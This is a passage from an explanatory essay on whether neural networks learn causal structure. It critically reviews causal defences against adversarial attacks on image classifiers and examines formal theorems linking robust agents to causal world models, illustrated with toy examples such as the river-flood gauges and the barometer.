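CausalAdv and DICE make a fairer comparison, since they share an architecture and both use adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, CausalAdv had a separation score of 0.90 and DICE 0.20, yet attacks lowered their accuracy by 28.7 and 29.8 percentage points, respectively. If separation were a major cause of robustness, these losses should have differed more.

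The score also doesn't measure whether either signal is causal. A signal of pure noise would be independent of everything and earn a perfect score. CausalAdv's supposed style signal comes close to this, because decoders could reconstruct almost nothing of the image from it. To establish whether separation affects robustness, researchers would have to train otherwise identical networks to different degrees of separation and then attack them.

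### Is a changed pixel an intervention?

The causal account treats an attack as an intervention that should leave the other causal mechanisms intact. *Where and How to Attack?* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) argues that many attacks ignore the process that generated the data. Its example is a bank that scores loan applicants on features that include income and the ratio of debt to income. If an applicant owes 20,000 and earns 50,000, her ratio is 0.4. If her income rose to 80,000, the ratio would fall to 0.25. An attacker who changes only the income entry to 80,000 leaves the ratio at 0.4, a combination that higher income alone could not produce.

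A linear model shows the effect on a predictor. With all coefficients and noise variances set to 1, their equations are

Y := X₁ + noise, X₂ := X₃ + Y + noise

X₁ and X₃ are independent noise. The best linear prediction of Y is 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ − 0.5X₃. If someone raises X₃ by 1 in the real process, X₂ also rises by 1. The two changes cancel, so the prediction stays the same, which is correct because X₃ has no effect on Y. If an attacker raises only the recorded value of X₃ by 1, the prediction falls by 0.5.

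The predictor's weight of −0.5 on X₃ correctly removes X₃'s contribution to X₂. The attack succeeds by breaking the relationship between X₃ and X₂ that makes this correction valid. In causal terms, the attacker intervenes on both variables, raising X₃ while holding X₂ fixed. A structural causal model can represent this joint intervention, but it is different from intervening on X₃ alone.

Some failures remain even when an attack respects the generating process. Intervening on X₂, an effect of Y, shifts the prediction by half the change in X₂ but does not change Y. This is a weakness of predicting from effects, and Cai and colleagues use it to decide which variables to attack.

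Unlike a change in income, an edit to a finished photograph has no later effects for the attacker to neglect. But it does replace the process that turned the scene into pixels, and whether this counts as an intervention within the model depends on the graph. It fits deep CAMA's graph badly because M is supposed to be set independently of the class, whereas an attacker chooses the perturbation using both the class and the network under attack. Zhang, Zhang and Li test deep CAMA against such attacks, but acknowledge that these attacks fall outside its design and might change the image's true class.

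CausalAdv's graph avoids the problem by including the perturbation E as a variable, with the label and the network's parameters among its causes. This makes every attack an intervention, but it also removes the reason to expect a stable relationship between the altered image and the label. That relationship depends on how the attacker chooses E, so it differs across networks and attacks.

Cai and colleagues propose an attack that changes a hidden cause, such as the background, and then generates a new image with all the effects of that change. They describe a network that labels a car as a satellite when the car appears in outer space. This attack follows the process that generates images, but it resembles a distribution shift more than a pixel attack, and a network could easily withstand one and not the other.

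### Generative modelling and regularisation

Even when a causal method is more robust than its rivals, the causal assumptions may not be the reason. *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes a small experiment that helps to separate the possibilities. The researchers made 2,000 artificial data points from two sets of hidden factors, of which only one determined the label, and attacked four models:

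- An ordinary classifier had the highest accuracy on unaltered data but fell to 0 percent when the attack limit reached 1.2.
- A plain generative classifier had the lowest accuracy on unaltered data but lost relatively little under attack.
- A model that generated both data and label from one undivided set of factors was still 61.4 percent accurate at a limit of 6.4.
- A model that also separated the two sets of factors was 71.8 percent accurate at that limit.

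Separating the factors added about ten points. Even without separation, these models outperformed the ordinary classifier by a much larger margin, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from modelling how the data arise. The data also came from the same causal graph that the best-performing model assumed.

The full system uses a diffusion model to clean the attacked image, then predicts the label from the estimated causal factors. It reached 86.4 percent average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, four points above the previous best. Scores for such complex systems are harder to trust, because a gradient attack has to work back through many generation steps and may fail only because the search was poor. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) selected a generative classifier from the same family as deep CAMA for testing, partly because its complexity made it hard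 to evaluate. To handle CIFAR-10, that classifier used features from an ordinary pretrained network instead of raw pixels, which gives an attacker another target.

Regularisation, meaning any penalty that keeps a network simple or smooth, is the other likely source of gains. In *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) build on a method that limits how much information about the image reaches the classifier. They add random noise to the network's internal features, measure how strongly the output responds, and penalise differences between the responses. They justify this by treating the noise as an instrument, a variable that affects the label only through the image's features. But the noise exists only inside the network, so the procedure measures how the network's features affect its own output, not how anything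 in the world affects the true label. Penalising uneven responses to noise could also plausibly smooth the network, whether or not the causal interpretation is correct.

On handwritten digits under a PGD attack, the original method was 41.8 percent accurate, the causal version 53.7 percent, and adversarial training 69.8 percent. Hua and colleagues cite a finding that methods of this type can have an uneven loss surface, which makes gradient attacks less effective. If that is the case here, part of the apparent robustness would disappear against a better attack.

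### A 2026 test against AutoAttack

The most recent of these methods is HICAT, which Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*. It builds on a form of adversarial training that also uses images altered to make the network more confident in the correct class. Luo and colleagues found that these alterations shift the network's attention from the object to the background, which they regard as non-causal.

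In the HICAT experiments, removing the background altogether was a poor solution because it substantially reduced accuracy for many ImageNet classes, although others lost little or even improved. HICAT therefore estimates whether each image's background helps or misleads the classifier, and reduces the background's influence on training accordingly. It locates the object with a map of the regions that another trained network relies on. "Causal" here means little more than "belonging to the object", and separating object from background depends on that other network having learned to rely on the right regions.

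Against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, HICAT was 54.6 percent accurate, compared with 53.1 percent for the same group's previous method, which always subtracted the background's contribution. Six other forms of adversarial training scored between 50.7 and 52.2 percent. HICAT was also the most accurate of the eight on unaltered images, at 85.9 percent, so it did not gain robustness by losing ordinary accuracy, though its accuracy still fell by more than 31 points under attack.

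Extra training data improved accuracy more than HICAT's new way of handling backgrounds. HICAT extends the group's previous method. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to the previous method's training raised its accuracy against AutoAttack from 53.1 to 56.5 percent, almost two points higher than HICAT without those images. HICAT trained with the same images reached 57.6 percent.

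## Whether fragility shows that causal structure was not learned

The argument from fragility has two premises:

1. A network that had learned the causal mechanisms behind its data would withstand random corruptions, distribution shifts and adversarial attacks.
2. Trained networks do not withstand them.

If both are true, trained networks have not learned the mechanisms.

The second premise is true of many networks and many changes, but not all. The taxi-route model trained on random walks performed well with detours, and adversarially trained classifiers keep much of their accuracy under moderate attacks.

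The first premise is more doubtful, and a small example is enough to refute it as it stands.

### A correct mechanism that is easy to attack

Suppose a river floods when the combined flow of a hundred streams exceeds 1,000 units. A network reads a gauge on each stream, adds the readings and predicts a flood if the total is above 1,000. This is the same rule that determines whether the river floods, so the network would correctly predict whether it would flood if engineers diverted any of the streams.

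One day the true total is 1,030, and an attacker lowers every reading by 0.5, or about 5 percent. The network computes a total of 980 and predicts no flood, but the river floods. Random errors of 0.5 in either direction would typically change the total by only 5.

The arithmetic is like that of the hundred weak features discussed earlier, but here the features are the causes of the flood, and the network combines them exactly as they combine to produce it. The network is still fragile even though it has learned the mechanism perfectly.

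A defender of the premise could reply that a complete causal model would include the gauges and the possibility of tampering. Including them helps only if the network can detect tampering. From the readings alone, a day with tampered gauges looks the same as a day when every stream runs slightly low.

Ordinary distribution shifts also cast doubt on the premise, since a model that has correctly learned one cause of its target can fail when an unobserved cause changes. In Nastl and Hardt's tasks, restricting models to plausible causes did not generally make them more stable.

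### A theorem about robust agents

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) provides the best formal reason to connect robustness with causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent can adapt well to a large enough set of shifts only if it has learned a causal model of the process behind its data. This holds for every design and every method of training.

In their decision task, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff, called *utility*, that depends on the decision and the environment. Classification is such a task if the decision is a label and the utility is the negative of the loss. The theorem has two main conditions. The decision must not influence the environmental variables that the utility depends on, which excludes most control tasks. The best decision rule must also depend on how the environment behaves,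 since otherwise an agent could do well without learning anything about it.

The shifts are built from *local interventions*, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on its own value. Examples are setting the variable to a fixed value, adding a constant to it, or turning every "yes" into a "no". The agent must handle all such interventions, alone or together, and random mixtures of them. The interventions can affect hidden variables as well as observed ones. The agent receives a description of each shift but no new training data.

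*Regret* is the expected utility an agent loses by not following the best decision rule for the shifted environment. The theorem assumes that the agent's regret is at most some number δ under every shift in the set.

### Reading a causal model from an agent's choices

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. In the barometer example, storms occur on 80 percent of low-pressure days and 10 percent of other days. Suppose an agent decides whether to open a harbour. Opening it scores 1 without a storm and 0 with one, and closing it always scores 0.5, so opening is best when the chance of a storm is below 0.5. We know these scores but not what causes storms, and we hide the barometer from the agent.

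To learn what low pressure does, we tell the agent that with probability q someone sets the pressure to low, and that otherwise someone prevents the storm. The chance of a storm is then 0.8q. An agent with zero regret opens the harbour when q is small and closes it once q passes 0.625. From this switching point alone, we can calculate the chance of a storm after someone lowers the pressure as 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

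At high pressure the best decision is to open, so we set the pressure high with probability q and force a storm otherwise. The chance of a storm is then 0.1q + (1 − q). The decision changes at about q = 0.556, and the same kind of calculation gives a 0.1 chance of a storm at high pressure. Setting the pressure therefore affects storms. If we set the needle instead, the decision changes at about q = 0.725 whether we set it low or high. The chance of a storm stays at its usual 31 percent in both cases, so the needle has no effect on storms.

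The general proof starts from the variables that directly affect utility and works back through their causes. When regret is zero, the agent's choices determine the causal graph over every variable that affects utility, directly or indirectly, and all of the graph's probabilities. The theorem holds for almost all environments. An exception is an environment where a variable changes only how widely an outcome varies, but the best decision depends only on the outcome's average.

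An agent with some regret may change its decision at the wrong point. If the harbour agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, its decision for low pressure can change anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875, so our estimate of the 80 percent chance could be anywhere from 73 to 89 percent. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. Because of this error, weak causal relations may be missing from the recovered graph.

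The theorem also explains why observational training alone can't guarantee this kind of robustness. Suppose someone adds 1 to every X in the two normal models from the opening section, which have the same joint distribution. The best prediction of Y is still 0.8x if X causes Y, but it becomes 0.8x − 0.8 if Y causes X, because then the change to X leaves Y as it was. Training data from either model can't determine which prediction is right, even if the network is also given the exact change to X. Richens and Everitt call this a hidden causal discovery problem within transfer learning.

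### The missing converse

Richens and Everitt's theorem states that a robust agent has a causal model. The argument from fragility depends on the converse, that an agent with a causal model is robust. This doesn't follow from the theorem, so an agent that is not robust could still have a causal model.

Failure can still be evidence that a network lacks a causal model. By the theorem, an agent without one must exceed the regret bound under some shift, so we would expect failures from it. The strength of this evidence depends on how often agents with a causal model fail in the same way. If every network without a causal model fails a test, and 90 percent of networks with one fail it too, a failure multiplies the odds that a network lacks a causal model by only about 1.1.

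Richens and Everitt also prove a result in the other direction. Given an accurate causal model, one can work out the best decision rule for any shift that comes from changing the mechanisms, and for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. With a slightly inaccurate model, regret grows in proportion to the inaccuracy. But this means only that the model contains enough information to find a good decision, and a network might contain the same information without ever carrying out the calculation. The earlier cow classifier, for example, encoded the animal but gave the background more weight.

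The argument from fragility has another gap because Richens and Everitt's agent is told what the shift is, while networks in real tests usually aren't. They use known shifts because these are easier to handle than unknown ones, so any knowledge an agent needs for known shifts is also necessary for unknown ones. But failing the harder test, with an unknown shift, doesn't show that a network would fail the easier one. If the flood network were told that every gauge reads 0.5 too low, it would only need to add 50 to its total.

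The same gap exists for adversarial attacks, which Richens and Everitt count among the changes that interventions can represent. An attack computed from the image alone fits their definition of a local intervention if the whole image is one variable, but usually not if each pixel is a separate variable, because the change to one pixel then depends on the others. In either case, the agent in the theorem would receive a description of the attack, while an ordinary classifier receives only the altered image.

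The theorem also uses "having a causal model" in a weak sense, meaning only that someone could calculate the model from the agent's decisions under all the shifts, so a lookup table of those decisions would qualify. The theorem does not imply that anything inside the agent corresponds to pressure or to the arrow from pressure to storms.

### Agents that pursue goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees the current state, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The theorem assumes that the agent's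 chance of achieving any goal of depth n or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Again, the proof recovers probabilities from choices. Suppose a robot's attempt to open a door works with an unknown probability P. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can commit to making 50 attempts of which at most k succeed, or to making 50 attempts of which more than k succeed. If P is 0.8, a good agent changes its choice when k is around 40. For the general case, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of P is at most

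√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.8, depth 51 and no avoidable failures, the bound is 0.08. If the agent achieves goals only half as often as it could, the bound rises to about 0.11. An agent that pursues long sequences of goals therefore needs an accurate model even if it often fails. But an agent whose goals concern only the next state needs no model of the probabilities, and Richens and colleagues construct one that behaves optimally whatever the probabilities are.

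Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violate the theorem's assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth they tried, the agents failed completely at some goals. They could still recover the environment's transition probabilities with a low average error, because the agents did well on average. So an agent can fail badly at some tasks even though its choices encode an accurate model of its environment. They add that an agent might have learned such a model but perform poorly because it makes mistakes in planning. They stress that the theorem proves that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

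Their theorem does not establish whether an agent must learn the causal relations within a single state. Suppose each state consists of the air pressure and the needle's position. To plan, an agent needs only the probability of each combination of pressure and needle position after each action. Those probabilities are usually compatible with a causal arrow in either direction between the two. If the agent can hold the needle, its model must include the result of doing so, but it need not include the results of interventions the agent cannot perform. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

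### Extensions in 2026

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that regret is low on average, and allows agents that choose at random or see only part of the environment. In the proof, the agent bets on events. If an event has an 80 percent chance, betting on it succeeds four times as often as betting against it, so an agent whose average regret on such bets is 0.05 can bet the wrong way only about 7 percent of the time.

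In partly hidden environments, the agent's memory must distinguish two histories that look the same at the moment if the agent should bet confidently in opposite ways after each. Simple bets for or against an event don't reveal its exact probability, but comparing the event with lotteries of known odds does.

Nayebi's agents still don't need to know the causal relations within a state, and their choices don't generally determine counterfactuals. Suppose each of two actions succeeds half the time. The second action might have succeeded in exactly the cases where the first failed, or in none of them, and an agent can make perfect decisions without knowing which.

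*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also covers agents that choose at random, provided that their success rate is more than half the best possible. A further result for agents that do not randomise uses much simpler goals, each a choice between only two sequences. The theorem holds even if all states look identical to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can move at random after deciding which of two outcomes is more likely. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world. For example, an agent rewarded for the needle's position need not know anything about pressure.

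Each of these theorems shows that an agent must have certain knowledge if it succeeds on particular tasks. As Nayebi notes, no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. An image classifier trained on ordinary photographs has been tested on very few of the relevant distinctions, so the theorems give little reason to think that it has a causal model, though they don't prove that it lacks one.

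### Four kinds of feature

Causal and non-causal features can each be robust or fragile, as an extension of the river example shows. The river floods if the streams together exceed 1,000 units or if the gate of an upstream dam is open. Officials raise a flag when they expect a flood, and a hundred shops each sell slightly more umbrellas in flood weather. The gate and the flag each read 0 or 10, and each stream and shop reads about 10. An attacker can change any reading by up to 0.5.

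| | Part of the mechanism that causes floods | Merely correlated with floods |
|---|---|---|
| Robust to small changes | Position of the dam gate | Position of the warning flag |
| Not robust to small changes | Total flow of the hundred streams | Total umbrella sales in the hundred shops |

In photographs, too, if annotators name animals from the finished pictures, a cow's outline helps cause the label and usually survives small changes to the pixels. A faint wing marking that distinguishes two bird species also helps cause the label, but a small change could erase it. Grass behind a cow is merely correlated with the label, but it is robust because turning a meadow into sand takes large changes. A faint pattern left by one photographer's camera could be both merely correlated with the label and easy to remove.

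A small attack can therefore reveal that a network uses stream gauges just as it can reveal that one uses umbrella sales. We would have to do something like raise the flag by hand to find out whether a network treats correlation as causation.

Making a network more robust can even make it rely less on the causes. If the flag is usually accurate and an attacker can tamper with the gauges, adversarial training may lead the network to rely on the flag. The network would then withstand every small attack but predict a flood whenever someone raised the flag, even if no flood was coming.

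### Real patterns, artefacts and the riddle of induction

Non-robust features also raise the philosophical question of whether a pattern that people can't see might still be real. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) connects this question with a puzzle posed by the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

Every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and "grue", which Goodman defined as green before some future time or blue after it. The evidence so far fits both descriptions, but they lead to different predictions once that time has passed. Goodman asked why we are entitled to expect green emeralds. The mention of a time in the definition of "grue" isn't enough reason to reject it, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart, "bleen", would have to mention a time to define "green". Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it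 is entrenched in our practices. W. V. Quine replied that the preference is not accidental, because evolution shaped our senses to notice features that helped our ancestors survive.

The coloured digits pose a similar problem. The networks preferred ink colour to shape because of their inductive bias, just as our preference for "green" may come from evolution.

Buckner argues that Quine's reply gives us a reason to trust the features we notice, but no reason to dismiss the ones we don't. Many birds have four types of colour receptor and can see differences in plumage that are invisible to most people. Buckner suggests that networks may likewise detect real patterns that people can't, and speculates that this partly explains the networks' success at predicting how proteins fold.

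A useful pattern can also be an *artefact*, which Buckner defines as a systematic pattern created by the interaction between an instrument and the world. The Doppler effect makes a passing train's horn seem to change pitch. It misleads a naive listener, but weather forecasters use the same effect to measure speed. Another artefact, the Gibbs phenomenon, appears when mathematicians approximate a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves. The total overshoots near the jump, and adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot is good evidence of where the jump is, though not of the signal's value there.

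If adversarial features are artefacts of this kind, a network that uses them has neither learned noise nor discovered a property of cats. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues doesn't settle whether they are. One critic objected that the changes to the images came from a network already trained on correct labels, so the second network may have learned partly from the first. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that only non-robust features could have passed from the first network to the second.

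Buckner proposes looking for the same feature with many different methods, because a feature that appears under all of them is less likely to be an artefact. A later study found that non-robust features are of little use to networks trained without class labels. By Buckner's test, this is evidence that those features are artefacts, though it is not decisive.

Even a real pattern need not be causal. Umbrella sales rise in flood weather, but they do not cause floods. Buckner asks whether a feature will keep predicting the label, and a feature can do that for centuries even if changing it would not change the label.

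### One standard for people and networks

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that critics often compare networks with an idealised picture of people. Experimenters made a similar mistake in research on animals when they tested children on a familiar adult's lap and chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with strangers, then treated the difference in scores as a difference in ability.

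Buckner sees the same problem in comparisons that use adversarial images. A classifier usually has to choose from a fixed list of labels, even when the image is meaningless, whereas a person can say that it isn't a picture of anything. People also distinguish what something looks like from what they think it is, as when a cloud looks like a dog. Nobody had trained the networks to make that distinction, so a strange label might be a reasonable answer to what the image most resembles.

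Two experiments that Buckner discusses suggest that people and networks have something in common here:

- Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered photographs in ways that could mislead people who had only a limited time to look. In one case, people often took an altered picture of a cat for a dog. Buckner describes this evidence as still controversial.
- Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people adversarial images, including apparently meaningless ones, and asked which label from a list a computer would choose. People guessed the network's label well above chance for most of the images.

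Zhou and Firestone's result shows that people can see the resemblance behind a network's answer, but only the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues tests whether an attack changes people's own judgements. Buckner gives no effect sizes for either experiment, and they matter because attacks can reduce a standard network's accuracy to zero. If similar changes lowered hurried people's accuracy by a few percentage points, people and networks would share a weakness but to very different degrees.

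Still, people's errors are a useful check on the argument from fragility. A stick half under water looks bent even to someone who understands refraction, and nobody concludes that this person knows no optics. The comparison isn't perfect, because the person can add that the stick is straight, whereas a classifier gives only one answer. But having only one answer makes it harder to infer what else the classifier has learned.

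Buckner explicitly leaves open whether networks can distinguish causation from correlation, and remarks that many people confuse the two. Judging people and networks by the same standard removes a bad reason for denying that networks have causal knowledge, but it is not evidence that they have any.

### Which failures count against which claims

Of the five claims about learning causal structure, wrong answers bear most directly on the claim that a network predicts interventions correctly.

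| Failure | Claim it counts against | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong label after someone recolours a digit | Predicting interventions on colour | Shape and colour always agreed in training |
| A wrong label for a cow on sand | Predicting interventions on the background, and using the factors as the true process does | The network encodes the cow but gives the background too much weight |
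| A wrong label for a blurred image | Predicting the effect of blurring | The blur removed information that the task requires |
| A wrong label after a pixel attack | Predicting the effect of such edits | A defect in one network, overlapping features, or weak but real patterns |
| A wrong forecast after an unobserved cause changes | None, if the input gives no sign of the change | The network lacks the necessary information |
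| A new rule that does not carry over between inputs with the same factor values | Falling back on the factors when learning | Too little further training, or factors that the input does not reveal |

The first four failures refute the claim about interventions, but only for the changes tested. A network might fail under pixel attacks and still correctly predict the effect of moving an object, or the reverse.

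A failure of this kind would be the strongest evidence against causal learning if the system had been told what changed. Suppose a language model reads that someone is holding the barometer's needle and still forecasts a storm from the needle. Missing information can't explain that error, and the test resembles the one in Richens and Everitt's theorem. Even then, the model might have the right causal knowledge and fail to apply it.

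Wrong answers alone don't count against the claim that the latent factors are decodable, since refitting a failed classifier's last layer can show that they still are. A probe that fails only during an attack is also weak evidence against the claim, because interference between features can cause errors in the probe as well as in the rest of the network.

A network's misclassifications also reveal little about whether it represents the relations among the factors. A classifier might represent those relations correctly but fail on every altered photograph because it doesn't use them to assign labels. It might also label every altered photograph correctly without needing to represent them. Testing whether a network represents these relations requires edits inside the network.
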